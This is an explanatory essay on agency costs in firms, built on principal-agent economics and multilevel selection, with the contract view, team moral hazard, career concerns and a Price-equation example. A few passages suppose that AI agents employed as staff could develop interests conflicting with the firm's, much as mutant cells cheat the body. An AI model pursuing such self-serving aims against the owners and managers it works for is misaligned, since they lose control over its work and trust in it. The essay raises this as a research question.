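# Employee self-interest and agency costs as selection within the firm, and what AI staff would change

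## Why the parts of a firm can work against the whole

A firm can act only through the people who work in it, and those people have their own aims, such as leisure, pay, rank, reputation and job security. Economists call the resulting losses to owners agency costs. One school of evolutionary thinkers explains the same losses biologically, arguing that self-serving behaviour spreads inside a firm and harms it, much as a line of rogue cells does in a body. People have long compared societies with organisms, and *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* traces the comparison from Plato's *Republic* and Hobbes's *Leviathan* to the sociology of Durkheim and Parsons. It has recently become a practical matter because firms have begun to give work to AI agents, which are software systems (usually built on a language model) that carry out multi-step tasks. If the losses come from employees' private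 interests, the staff of a firm who had none might work together as the parts of a body do, but AI staff might also bring conflicts of their own.

### A merger that pays the wrong person

Suppose a chief executive wants to buy a competitor. Her company is worth $10 billion, and she owns 0.1% of it, or $10 million in shares. The purchase would cost $300 million more than the competitor is worth to the company, so her shares would lose $300,000 in value. But she would then run a larger company, have more status among her peers and get, say, $1 million a year more in pay. She would recover her loss within four months, while the other shareholders would never recover theirs. These figures are invented, though a wide range of others would give the same result.

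Harford and Li's *Decoupling CEO Wealth and Firm Performance* (2007) found that even when a merger left the buying company's shareholders worse off, its chief executive came out better off three quarters of the time. The shares of the buyers that did badly lagged the market by roughly 52 percent, according to the University of Washington's *CEOs reap financial benefits from mergers regardless of stock performance* (2007). But the new stock and options that came with the larger company more than covered what the chief executives lost on the shares they already held. Companies with stronger boards kept their chief executive's pay sensitive to poor results after the deal.

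The link between mergers and pay has since faded, at least in the United States. Bargeron and Denis (2021), in *Acquisitions and CEO Compensation Changes*, compared years when a company announced a sizeable acquisition with years when it did not. Between 1993 and 2005, chief executives' pay rose about 8 percentage points more in the acquisition years. Between 2006 and 2018, there was no significant difference. The earlier effect came from deals the buyer paid for entirely with its own shares, which fell from 23 percent of acquisitions to 6 percent.

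Bargeron and Denis also doubt that greed explains the earlier effect. The raises did not go with weak corporate governance, they went mostly to chief executives who had been earning little, and they came as risky stock rather than salary. Their own explanation is that a seller who accepts the buyer's shares has to worry that those shares are overpriced, and a buyer can calm the worry by tying its chief executive's pay to the share price. There is a further reason for caution, which they take from a 1986 paper by Richard Roll: a chief executive may overpay simply because she overrates her own ability to run the target. A bad merger is therefore weak evidence of a selfish one. (Pay is also only part of the temptation. A study of pay cannot detect the pleasure of running something bigger.)

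The principal-agent problem makes the invented case possible. It arises when one party, the principal, relies on another who wants something different and knows more about what is being done. Here the shareholders are the principal. If they could see that the competitor was overpriced, they could block the purchase, and if the manager cared only about the value of their shares, she would not propose it. Economists call the party who acts "the agent", but since that word now also refers to software, "employee" and "manager" are clearer. Agency costs include what the principal spends on monitoring, what the employee spends on giving assurances (economists call this bonding), and the loss that remains after both.

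The problem takes several forms. Shirking is working less hard than the job requires when nobody can easily measure the effort. Empire building is enlarging the firm, or one's own department, past the point where growth is profitable, because power and salary tend to rise with size. Career concerns are an employee's interest in what future bosses and employers will think of her ability. They can make her work harder, but they can also make her avoid a worthwhile project if she would be blamed for its failure.

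### Cells that cheat

A human body grows from a single cell, so its cells are almost genetically identical, which largely explains why they cooperate. A liver cell leaves no descendants outside the body, but the eggs or sperm carry the same genes, so when the liver cell helps the body, it also helps pass those genes to the next generation.

Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025), in *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, identify six kinds of cooperation that complex bodies depend on: cells limit their division, die when they should, share resources, specialise, maintain their common surroundings and stay close together. Each of these can break down. For example, a mutation that frees a cell from the limits on division gives it more descendants within the body but makes the body less likely to survive and reproduce. During fasting, healthy cells stop dividing and protect themselves,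 whereas cancer cells often keep dividing.

Small advantages compound. Suppose one cell in a million has a mutation that gives it ten percent more surviving descendants than its neighbours in each round of division. If the advantage holds, its descendants make up half the tissue after about 145 rounds.

Biologists call this cheating, though a cheating cell has no plan. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) defines cheating as a breakdown of shared rules that gives the cheating cell an advantage over other cells, and states that the term does not mean an evolved strategy. Breaking a rule does not always help the cell. Maley and colleagues point out that many genes for cooperation descend from genes that helped single-celled ancestors survive, so a mutation in one of them may harm the cell that carries it.

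The chief executive, by contrast, can foresee what the merger will do for her. She can act on that foresight even if none of her ancestors profited from mergers and her behaviour never spreads to anyone else. Like the mutant cell, she is a part that gains from something that harms the whole. Whether the likeness goes further depends on whether selection also multiplies self-serving behaviour in firms.

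### Selection on parts and on wholes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) starts with a herd of deer in which some run faster than others. The faster deer escape predators more often and leave more offspring, which tend to be fast too, so the average deer gets faster over the generations. Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, reduces this process to three conditions. The members of a population must vary in some trait, the variation must go with differences in fitness (success in surviving and reproducing), and fitness must be heritable. These conditions aren't specific to deer or genes, so the same reasoning applies to cells in a body, to whole bodies and, if the conditions hold, to ways of behaving in an office.

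Employees in a firm clearly vary in how they behave. Differences in success would be promotions, raises and surviving the next round of layoffs. Inheritance is more doubtful, because behaviours would have to be passed on through imitation, training and hiring. For example, a manager who rose by taking credit for other people's work may pick deputies who do the same. Within-firm selection is the spread of some behaviours over others in these ways. Between-firm selection acts on whole firms, which grow, are copied or fail depending on how they perform.

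Both can happen at once and pull in opposite directions. Imagine two firms of 100 people each. Some employees share their sales leads and others hoard them. In either firm a hoarder gets ahead of a sharer and so trains more newcomers in his ways, but the firm with more sharing wins more business and hires more people. With invented but consistent rates of growth, a few years might look like this:

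| | Sharers at the start | Sharers later |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 144 of 184 (78%) |
| Firm B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 16 of 96 (17%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 160 of 280 (57%) |

Sharing declined inside each firm but increased overall, because Firm A nearly doubled while Firm B shrank. If the two firms had grown at the same rate, sharing would have declined overall too. Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, likewise use George Price's equation to write the total effect of selection as the sum of selection between groups and average selection within them. In the history of life, these two parts have mattered most when free-living units were merging into larger ones. Okasha (2009), in *Units and levels of selection*, notes that selection can operate at both levels at once during such a transition.

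Selection between groups is not enough to make the groups look well designed. Gardner (2017), in *Group Selection*, defines adaptation as the appearance of design, which natural selection produces. Gardner and Grafen found that between-group selection shapes groups as if each were pursuing its own reproductive success only when the members are genetically identical or when something represses competition among them. In Firm A, the hoarders are still gaining on the sharers, so the firm meets neither condition.

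The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses moths and finches to distinguish two meanings of "adaptation". When soot darkened the English countryside, dark peppered moths, which already existed, became more common. Darwin's finches developed new beak shapes through many rounds of selection. Some biologists call both results adaptations, while others use the word only for results like the beaks. The broader meaning suits firms better, since few firms have a history long enough to develop new features through many rounds of selection. A firm-level adaptation is then a feature that exists because it made firms that had it do better than firms that lacked it. An audit department that exists only because a regulator demanded it is not an adaptation in this sense, even if it does the firm a great deal of good.

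### What "organism-like" means

Queller and Strassmann (2016), in *Problems of multi-species organisms*, define an organism as a unit whose parts cooperate a great deal and conflict very little. A malaria parasite and its host affect each other's physiology in many ways, but they are not one organism, because much of what each does thwarts the other. Their earlier paper, *Beyond society* (2009), leaves out several traits that people usually expect of organisms, including physical contact between the parts, growth from a single cell, close kinship and membership in one species. So the fact that a firm's staff are unrelated and go home in the evening does not rule out comparing the firm to an organism. The comparison depends on how much the staff cooperate and how much they conflict.

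Both of those come in degrees. Clarke remarks that real organisms almost never reach the ideal, and some conflict persists among the parts of all but perhaps the tiniest. Díaz-Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues stress in *Contextual organismality* (2016) that the degree can also change with circumstances. Rival honeybee queens fight to the death when a colony reproduces, but once a single queen remains, the colony becomes highly cooperative. Social amoebae hunt alone while food lasts. When they starve, they join into one crawling body, and some of them die to form the stalk that lifts the others. The people in a firm may likewise work together in a crisis but fight over who will be the next chief executive.

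Biologists disagree about whether human groups count as individuals in their own right. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, call a group a new individual only if its members can no longer reproduce except as parts of it and conflict among them is negligible. They judge that human societies fail both tests. *Multilevel Selection Theory and Major Evolutionary Transitions* argues instead that human evolution probably was a transition to a new kind of individual. Firms look like a weaker case than those human groups, because an employee, unlike a liver cell, can resign and earn a living elsewhere. "Organism-like" is therefore a more useful term than "organism", because it allows for differences of degree between firms and leaves open whether any firm comes close to being an organism.

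### Five positions, three disagreements

There are five competing views on what this means for firms. The last two concern AI staff, meaning AI agents that do the work of employees and managers.

- Self-serving behaviour is a problem of contracts and information, which owners can reduce with better pay schemes and closer monitoring.
- It is the result of selection at two levels, in which behaviours spread inside a firm even as they weaken it against other firms.
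- There is too little selection, among employees or among firms, for the comparison with organisms to hold.
- AI staff without private interests would remove the conflict and make a firm far more like an organism.
- AI staff would bring new conflicts in place of the old ones.

The contract view and the two-level view differ first on whether self-serving behaviours are selected inside firms, and at what cost. The contract view does not require selection, because one far-sighted manager is enough to cause the loss. The two-level view needs evidence that such behaviour helps people advance, that others then adopt it, and that it costs the firm enough to matter when firms compete.

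Bodies and firms also differ in what keeps their parts in line. In bodies, shared descent does much to prevent cheating, and so does policing, which is action by other members or a specialised part that removes the gain from cheating. Firms have auditors, bosses and bonuses. How much a firm could expect to gain by replacing its staff with AI depends partly on whether these do the same job as the controls in bodies or a different and weaker one.

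The remaining disagreement is over whether AI agents have interests that differ from the firm's. The optimists' best argument is that an AI agent has no mortgage to pay and may not care about rank. But a mutant cell has no desires either, and it still does damage because cells vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and the copies inherit the difference. All of this could also be true of a population of AI agents, even if none of them had desires.

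## The economists' view: a problem of contracts and information

Most economists who study the firm take self-interest as given. An employee wants money, leisure and standing, and will want them just as much next year. The firm has to find terms that make it worth her while to do what the owners want. This account does not require any behaviour to spread from one employee to another. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) presents managing such conflicts of interest at the lowest possible cost as the idea that drove the financial economist Michael Jensen.

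### What a dollar of the firm's money costs a manager

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) introduced the division of agency costs into monitoring, bonding and remaining loss. Their "monitoring" covers budgets, pay schemes and operating rules as well as watching people work. Bonding includes a manager's promise to let an outside accountant audit the books and her agreement to limits on her powers.

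Economists trace the loss to how much of each expense the person who decides on it bears herself. A sole owner who spends a dollar of the firm's money on thicker carpets pays the full dollar. If she sells 5 percent of the shares, that dollar of carpet costs her only 95 cents, so she buys a little more. The chief executive in the invented merger owned 0.1 percent of her company, so each dollar of its money she spent cost her a tenth of a cent.

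Suppose (again with invented figures) that an owner sells half of a firm worth $10 million. She now finds it worthwhile to spend $400,000 of the firm's money on comforts worth only $250,000 to her, because her share of the cost is $200,000. But the buyers expect this, so they value the firm at $9.6 million and pay $4.8 million for their half. Her own half is also worth $4.8 million, so she bears the whole $400,000 cost and is $150,000 worse off even after counting the comforts.

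She would therefore like to limit her own spending. Suppose $40,000 of auditing would hold it to $100,000, spent on the comforts she values most, which are worth $70,000 to her. The firm is then worth $9.86 million and she is only $70,000 worse off, so she will ask for the audit herself. Agency costs come to $140,000, of which $40,000 is monitoring and $100,000 is the remaining loss. If she hires the auditor, the $40,000 counts as bonding instead, but she bears it either way. A stricter audit could stop the last $100,000 of spending, but nobody would want it if it cost another $120,000.

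Carpets are a convenient example, but Jensen and Meckling think the most important conflict is probably that a manager with a small stake in the firm has less reason to look for profitable new ventures, which are tiring and worrying to learn about. They also expect agency costs at every level of a firm, since a chief executive cannot perfectly control her vice presidents either.

They argue that a firm is a legal fiction where many contracts meet, and that its "behaviour" is like that of a market. Few people ask what the wheat market wants, and they think it is just as misleading to ask what a firm wants. In their view, a firm is hard to compare to a body because it consists only of people whose contracts fit together well or badly, with no organism for employees to betray.

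### Ten partners and an outsider

Shirking is hardest to control when people work together and only the joint result is visible. Alchian and Demsetz's *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972) gives the example of two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how much each man lifted, so each can ease off and let the other bear part of the loss. Alchian and Demsetz propose that one member specialise in monitoring the rest, with the power to hire and fire. The monitor might shirk too, so he keeps whatever is left after everyone else is paid, and any shirking he overlooks reduces his own income. They think this arrangement is what makes a business a firm. Jensen and Meckling agree that monitoring matters but object that joint work explains only a small fraction of what people in firms do.

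Holmstrom (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analyzed the case where nobody can observe each member's effort, so pay can depend only on total output. Suppose ten partners share output equally. Output is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of *a* costs a partner *a*²/2. The marginal cost of effort is then *a*, and each unit of effort adds one unit of output, so the partners as a group do best if each works until *a* = 1. Each would get 1, bear a cost of 0.5, and net 0.5. But a partner keeps only a tenth of what he adds, so he stops at *a* = 0.1. Total output is then 1, and each partner gets 0.1, bears a cost of 0.005, and nets 0.095.

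The same calculation for teams of other sizes gives:

| Partners | Effort of each | Total output | Net gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 |

Total output stays the same as partners join, because the others reduce their effort by just enough to offset the newcomer's work. If everyone worked at full effort, each partner would net 0.5 regardless of the team's size.

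No other way of splitting the output would help, so long as the partners divide exactly what they produce. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof. Suppose all ten partners are working fully, and then one of them slacks a little and output falls by one cent. He has saved himself about a cent's worth of effort, and he could be any of the ten. To deter each of them, the rule must take at least a cent from every partner. That makes ten cents, but output has fallen by only one, so the other nine cents would have to leave the team, and the partners would no longer be dividing everything they produce.

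So the team needs an outsider, or at least a way to throw money away. Suppose the ten partners produce 10 with full effort, and each receives 0.9 if output reaches 10 and nothing if it falls short. A partner who expects the others to work fully will now do so himself, because he nets 0.4 by working and at best zero by slacking. The outsider keeps the remaining 1. This gives a reason for firms to have owners who do not work in them. It differs from Alchian and Demsetz's reason because the owner doesn't have to watch anyone and only has to take the money when the team misses its target.

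The scheme can still fail. If each partner expects the others to do nothing, he does nothing too, since reaching 10 alone would cost him 50. The outsider also gains from failure, because she keeps 1 if the team succeeds and nearly 10 if it just misses. She could pay one partner 2 to ease off, and both would come out ahead. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that the scheme does not generally produce the best effort when team members dislike risk. He found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low, can then produce the best effort in more cases than any other rule that keeps the money inside the team.

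Team size matters even when there is an owner, so that the team's pay need not add up to its output. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, showed that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the principal sees only joint output, and found American survey data on workers consistent with this. A large firm would then lose more to slack than a small one even if it hired the same kind of people.

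### Working for the next employer

Career concerns can make an employee work hard even without a bonus. Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) is the standard treatment, and a two-year version of its model is enough to show how they work.

Each year her output is her ability plus her effort plus luck. Nobody, including her, knows her ability for certain, and employers see only output. They compete for her, so each year she earns the output they expect of her. Effort costs her *a*²/2, as before, so the efficient amount is still 1.

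She makes no effort in the second year, because there is no later wage for it to raise. Employers know this, so her second-year wage equals their estimate of her ability. They form this estimate by subtracting expected effort from her first-year output, then taking a weighted average of the result and their original estimate. The weight on the first-year result is *h*ₑ/(*h*₀ + *h*ₑ). Here *h*₀ is the precision of the original estimate (one divided by its variance), and *h*ₑ is the precision of output as a sign of ability, which is higher when luck matters less.

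An extra unit of first-year effort raises output by one unit and next year's wage by that weight. She discounts next year's money by a factor δ, and she works until the cost of a little more effort equals what it will bring her:

*a*₁ = δ × *h*ₑ/(*h*₀ + *h*ₑ)

If δ is 0.9 and the two precisions are equal, the weight is one half and her first-year effort is 0.45, a little under half the efficient amount.

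Employers expect her effort of 0.45 and allow for it, so in equilibrium it does not make her look more able than she is. But she would be worse off if she made no effort, because employers would still subtract 0.45 from her output and attribute half of the shortfall to low ability. Her next wage would fall by 0.225, which is worth about 0.20 to her today, and she would save only 0.10 in effort.

Longer careers give stronger incentives at the start, but the incentives still disappear by the end. Over three years the same figures give efforts of 0.72, 0.30 and 0. Effort drops partly because she has fewer years left and partly because employers grow more certain how able she is, so each new result counts for less. Over five years, first-year effort reaches 1.03, which is slightly too high even from the firm's point of view, because the firm eventually has to compensate her for her exhaustion.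 Jensen and Meckling noticed that a reputation for treating investors well restrains a manager less as she nears retirement, because her successors bear more of the harm if it is lost. They mention one remedy, a pension she can still forfeit.

In these examples career concerns help the firm, because what impresses employers is also what produces output. They can harm the firm when the two differ. Suppose a manager is offered a difficult project that would be profitable on average but would also reveal how good her judgment is. Employers' estimates of her judgment are right on average, so taking the project would not change her expected future pay, but it would make that pay less certain. If she dislikes risk, she would rather turn it down, and the firm loses a good project even though no one was lazy or greedy.

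### Growth, lobbying and the wrong kind of effort

Empire building needs money that nobody has asked for back. Jensen's *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986) defines free cash flow as what a company has left after it has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would like to have this money. A manager who pays it out, however, shrinks the resources she controls and may later have to ask investors for funds, who will want to know what they are for. Her pay also tends to rise with the company's sales. Jensen's main example was the American oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. It had far more cash than good places to drill, and companies went on exploring at a loss or bought unrelated businesses. (Mobil bought the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores.)

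Jensen's remedy was debt. A manager can cut a dividend and keep her job, but if she misses interest payments, the creditors can take the company to court, so debt forces her to pay out the cash. Debt also creates a conflict between owners and lenders, which Jensen and Meckling had described ten years earlier. Nobody will lend $100 million to an owner who has put in $10,000, because she would want to gamble with it. She would collect most of the winnings, and the lenders would bear most of the losses. So the amount of debt that best restrains a manager's spending may be too much for the lenders.

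Lower down, employees can gain by lobbying their bosses instead of doing their jobs. Milgrom's *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (1988) treats this lobbying as a cost of giving managers discretion. Suppose two employees want the same transfer to a pleasant city. The transfer is worth $20,000 to either of them, but the firm would gain only $1,000 from choosing the more suitable one. If their boss is open to argument, each may spend weeks building a case. The firm can do better with a rule, such as seniority, that gives them nothing to argue about, even though the rule sometimes picks the wrong person. Milgrom advises limiting discretion over decisions that matter a great deal to employees and little to the organisation. This explains some of the rigidity that people complain about in large firms without assuming incompetence.

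Stronger incentives can also draw effort to the wrong tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered employees who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may stop teaching anything the test leaves out. Or suppose an employee divides ten hours between selling, which her boss can measure, and training newcomers, which he can't. The first five hours of either task are worth $100 an hour to the firm, and any further hours are worth $20. With a flat salary she doesn't mind which she does, so she divides the day evenly as her boss asks, and the firm gets $1,000. If he adds a small commission, she sells for all ten hours, and the firm gets $600. A flat salary may therefore be the better contract, even though it doesn't reward her for working harder.

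### The remedies and their limits

Each remedy leaves part of the problem unsolved. A larger stake in the company makes a manager care more about its value, but it also exposes her to luck, so she will want higher pay in return. Jensen and Meckling point out that an ordinary salary has the opposite fault. It resembles a debt the company owes her, because she gains little if the company does very well and may lose everything if it goes bankrupt. She may therefore be more cautious than shareholders would like. Stock options can offset this by giving her a share of the gains when the company does well.

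Shareholders who monitor a company face the same problem as the ten partners. Suppose a company has a thousand equal shareholders, and one of them could raise its value by $100,000 by checking the accounts, which would take $1,000 worth of her time. Her share of the gain would be only $100, so she doesn't check them. Shareholders can appoint a board to do the checking, but directors also have their own careers and friendships to protect. Someone may buy enough shares to make monitoring worthwhile, and Jensen and Meckling expect this to happen when the savings exceed the cost of buying the shares.

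Competition among employees is another possible check. A boss who compares two salespeople in the same market can tell bad luck from low effort, since a slump would hurt both salespeople. According to Holmstrom, such competition is valuable only as a way of extracting information. If promotion is seen as selection, competition also matters because it determines which kinds of people, and which habits, end up in charge.

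In *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* (1980), Fama put more faith in the market for managers. He argued that employers will adjust a manager's future wage to reflect what she does now, so in effect she pays later for what she wastes. He added that managers watch those above and below them, since a badly run company damages everyone's prospects, and that outside directors have their own reputations to protect. The career-concerns model provides a rough check on the wage argument. If a manager's career never ends, her ability drifts so that employers always put half their weight on the latest result, and her discount factor is 0.9, then her effort settles at about 0.82. It reaches the efficient level of 1 only if she values next year's pay as much as this year's. The market can therefore do a good deal to discipline managers, but less when they are impatient or near retirement.

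Contracts have gaps because nobody can write down what an employee or an AI agent should do in every situation. In *The Theory of the Firm and Its Critics*, Foss and Klein (2005) review a further complaint, that economists assume people work only for outside rewards. Some critics argue that bonuses and close supervision weaken the wish to do a job well for its own sake. Others make a stronger claim, that controls reduce employees' loyalty and so cause the shirking they were supposed to prevent. Foss and Klein find little systematic evidence for this second claim, but they regard richer assumptions about motivation as a promising way to improve the theory. If the critics are even partly right, a firm's contracts help determine how self-interested its employees are.

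### Is the remaining loss the cheapest attainable?

Jensen and Meckling argue that the loss that remains is not waste. An owner who sells shares bears the agency costs herself, as the $10 million example showed, so she has an incentive to keep them as low as she can. Calling the firm wasteful because it would be worth more if managers obeyed perfectly and for free is, they argue, like calling the world inefficient because iron ore is scarce.

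The argument is convincing for the case Jensen and Meckling analyse, in which one founder sells shares to investors who can foresee what she will do. It is much less convincing for a large old company, where the founder who bore the cost may be long dead and the people who now choose the pay scheme may be the ones it is supposed to restrain. They say that they have not worked out the case of the very large corporation whose managers own little or none of it, the case that most worries people about agency costs. They also treat the firm as making a single decision about production and finance, whereas a real company can go on bending its rules for decades.

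They also argue that corporations in general have so far "survived the market test", since investors were free to put their money elsewhere and other forms of organisation were available. This is evidence that the corporation beats the alternatives people have tried, but not that its agency costs are as low as they could be. They themselves reject the common belief that competition removes such costs, because a firm will not go out of business if its competitors waste just as much. If every firm in an industry overpays its managers by the same amount, for example, all of them can survive.

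The claim is also hard to test, because economists can usually see only the arrangements that firms chose. Foss and Klein report that nearly all empirical work on the theory of the firm assumes these are efficient. One defence of this assumption is Oliver Williamson's rule that an arrangement counts as inefficient only if someone can describe a better one and put it in place at a net gain. The rule sensibly discourages comparing real firms with imaginary ones, but applied too freely it justifies any arrangement, because a firm's failure to adopt a reform is taken as proof that the reform would have brought no net gain.

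Foss and Klein describe one of the few attempts at a direct test, which Klein made with Lasse Lien in 2004. Lien and Klein looked at which industries American companies tended to combine. If competition weeds out bad combinations, the common ones should be better on average than the rare ones, and companies should tend to leave industries that seldom go with the rest of their business. Data from the early 1980s showed that companies did tend to leave such industries, even after Lien and Klein allowed for other features of the firms and industries. But conglomerates were breaking up anyway at the time, so some companies may have been following fashion. And because the test concerns which businesses belong together, it provides little evidence about whether managers' pay or boards are as good as they could be.

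The claim that the remaining loss is the smallest attainable is well supported where one person bears the cost and chooses the contract, but has little support where ownership is scattered. The size of the loss in practice is a separate, empirical question. The contract view doesn't need selection among employees, but its claim of efficiency often relies on selection between firms. When critics ask how people with limited foresight could have found the best arrangements, economists often answer that competition removes firms with bad ones. Foss and Klein conclude that this argument works only where selection is strong, and they list several things that can weaken selection: inefficient competitors, protective regulation, barriers to takeover, and conditions that change faster than firms can be sorted.

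## The multilevel view: employees and firms are selected at the same time

Economists who argue that competition weeds out badly run firms rely on selection only among firms. Johnson, Price and Van Vugt (2013), in *Darwin's Invisible Hand*, point out that this fits badly with the usual assumption that people are self-interested. If selection acts on groups, it should favour people who put the group first, so the members of a firm would have to be both selfish and selfless. Johnson et al. resolve this contradiction by considering selection on individuals and groups together, which biologists call multilevel selection.

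This approach differs from the contract view of agency costs mainly in how quickly it predicts behaviour will change. If employees simply respond to their contract terms, new terms should change their behaviour almost at once. If self-serving habits spread inside the firm, behaviour should change more slowly, because the old terms have also affected who is in charge and what newcomers have learned. A bank that abolishes sales commissions, for example, would still have the managers who rose by chasing them.

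### One problem with three names

Economists describe a third problem, hold-up, alongside those of the chief executive who overpays for a competitor and the partner who lets the other nine do the work. Suppose a supplier spends $5 million on a press that can make parts for only one carmaker. Once the press is in place, the carmaker can demand a lower price, because the supplier has no other use for the press. A supplier who foresees this may not buy it, which would leave both companies worse off.

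In the draft paper *An Evolutionary Theory of the Firm*, Stoelhorst argues that all three are cases of one problem. People who depend on one another do best as a group when they cooperate, but each can gain in the short run by not cooperating.

Economists since Ronald Coase have usually explained firms as an alternative to buying and selling in the market. Stoelhorst asks instead how creatures that compete as individuals came to live in an economy of competing groups. He credits law, along with the social norms and moral sentiments that humans evolved. By moral sentiments he means all the motives that lead people away from their material self-interest. Because a firm is a legal person, it can own its machines and go on competing while its members come and go. Investors in a public company can sell their shares, but they can't withdraw their part of the assets. He argues that such groups can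 arise whenever their advantage over other groups is larger than the cost of suppressing competition inside them.

Stoelhorst and Richerson (2013), in *A naturalistic theory of economic organization*, argue that modern firms depend on cultural "work-arounds" for tribal instincts, which evolved when competing groups were much smaller. Johnson, Price and Van Vugt add that people cooperate in ways that benefited their ancestors as individuals, so they inherited tendencies both to seek status and to avoid free riders.

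These are mostly claims about the distant past. Tribal life could have left people with tastes for rank and fairness that affect how they behave at work, even if no habit spreads inside a firm today. Evidence for moral sentiments therefore supports a richer account of motives, which some critics of the contract view also want, but it does not show that agency costs come from within-firm selection. Within-firm selection requires something inside present-day firms to make some habits more common than others.

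### What the market rewards and what the firm rewards

The firm's own reward system is a good candidate for that mechanism. Levinthal points out in *Selection* that markets deliver profits and losses to the firm as a whole, not to the people or ideas inside it. Employees get pay, budgets and promotions, which depend on how the firm keeps its accounts and whom it chooses to credit. He calls this the firm's "artificial selection environment", as opposed to the market's "natural" one. Like animal breeders, managers choose which traits to favor, and they may choose the wrong ones.

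Levinthal takes an example from Robert Burgelman's work on the chip maker Intel. Intel's internal test for assigning factory capacity followed the market. The products with the best profit margins got the capacity, so production moved from memory chips to logic chips as the market changed. Its test for assigning research money did not follow the market. It was based on Intel's idea of itself as a memory company, and most of the money went on supporting memory.

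Nobody in the Intel story needs to have been selfish. Levinthal writes mostly about the selection of projects and products, so applying his argument to self-serving conduct extends it. The extension is plausible, partly because firms have to judge people and projects before the full results are in. In Levinthal and Posen's model, projects that concentrate on one part of a problem make quick progress and survive early reviews more often, but among the survivors, the projects that tackled the whole problem perform better. A plant manager who skips maintenance could similarly show two excellent years and win a promotion before the machines break down, and her former deputies will have seen how she did it.

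It also matters whether a firm measures results by department or for the whole company. Fresh Economic Thinking's *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* gives the example of a company with two departments. Each can choose project A, which earns it 20 but costs the other department 15, or project B, which earns it 10 and harms nobody. Each does better with A whatever the other does, but the company makes only 10 in total if both choose A, compared with 20 if both choose B. A company that promotes department heads on their own department's results will therefore promote the ones who choose A.

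The company could judge the two departments jointly, but then neither head would get full credit for good work or full blame for bad. Levinthal argues that no way of dividing up a firm avoids this trade-off. Separate budgets give people strong incentives but hide the harm they do to others, while common budgets reveal that harm but weaken the incentives. If he is right, even a well-run firm will sometimes reward conduct that hurts it, and the multilevel view depends on this being so.

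### The arithmetic of two levels

Price's equation can quantify the two effects. An example from Fresh Economic Thinking has four firms with 20 staff each. Some staff are cooperators, and the others are defectors, who blame or undermine their colleagues. Staff interact in random pairs. Two cooperators earn 10 each, and two defectors earn 5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 15 and the cooperator earns nothing.

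| Cooperators among 20 staff | Cooperator's average payoff | Defector's average payoff | Firm's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | – | 10 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 8.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |

In every mixed firm, a defector earns 5 more than a cooperator, but firms with more cooperators earn more per employee. In the original version of the example, selection acts only on whole firms. The firm with 5 cooperators closes and the firm with 20 doubles in size to take over its customers, so the number of cooperators rises from 50 to 65 out of 80.

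Now suppose that habits also spread inside firms, in proportion to what they earn. In the firm with 15 cooperators, a defector earns 12.5 against a cooperator's 7.5, so he passes on his ways to five newcomers for every three who learn from a cooperator. Firms grow in proportion to their average payoff. Price's equation for the change in the overall share of cooperators is then:

Δp̄ = Cov(*W*, *p*)/W̄ + E(*W* × Δ*p*)/W̄

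Here *p* is the share of cooperators in a firm, *W* is the firm's average payoff, and Δ*p* is the change in *p* inside that firm. A bar and E both mean an average over all four firms.

- **Cov(*W*, *p*)/W̄** is the between-firm term. The covariance is positive when firms with more cooperators also have higher payoffs. To find it, multiply each firm's distance from the average payoff (8.125) by its distance from the average share of cooperators (0.625), then average the four results. This gives 0.391, and dividing by 8.125 gives +0.048.
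- **E(*W* × Δ*p*)/W̄** is the within-firm term. The share of cooperators stays at 100% in the best firm and falls from 75% to 64%, from 50% to 33% and from 25% to 10% in the others. Weighting each fall by the firm's payoff gives an average of −0.781, and dividing by 8.125 gives −0.096.

The total is −0.048, so the overall share of cooperators falls from 62.5% to 57.7%. The most cooperative firms grow fastest, but defectors' gains inside the mixed firms lower the share of cooperators by twice as much as that growth raises it.

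Firms can slow the spread of defection among their staff. Let *s* be the fraction of the defectors' advantage that turns into extra followers inside the firm. The change in the cooperators' share is then 0.048 − 0.096*s*, which is positive only if *s* is below one half. Suppose firms learn enough about who did what to take back 3 of the 5 points that a defector gains, and share them among all the staff. Then *s* is 0.4 and cooperators rise to 63.5%. If firms recover only 2 points, *s* is 0.6 and cooperators fall to 61.5%.

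Promotion by seniority, which Milgrom recommends to stop employees from lobbying, also prevents a defector from using his gains to get promoted, though others may still imitate him. An audit that recovers misspent money also lowers *s*. In the contract view, these measures change what an employee wants to do today, but in the multilevel view they also affect how many people behave like her in ten years. They cost money, and a firm that spends too much on them will fall behind competitors that spend less.

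### Why the threshold is not always one half

The threshold depends on how unevenly cooperators are spread across the four firms. If each firm had 12 or 13 of the 50, the between-firm term would almost vanish and cooperation would decline at practically any *s* above zero. Biologists measure this clustering as relatedness, which is how much more alike two members of a group are in some heritable trait than two random members of the population. With these payoffs the threshold for *s* is *R*/(1 − *R*), where *R* is relatedness. In the example *R* is one third, so the threshold is one half. It falls to one ninth if *R* is 0.1, and it no longer prevents cooperation from spreading once *R* passes one half. For employees, relatedness in this sense means shared habits, not kinship. A firm can raise it by hiring people who already work the way it does or by training newcomers thoroughly.

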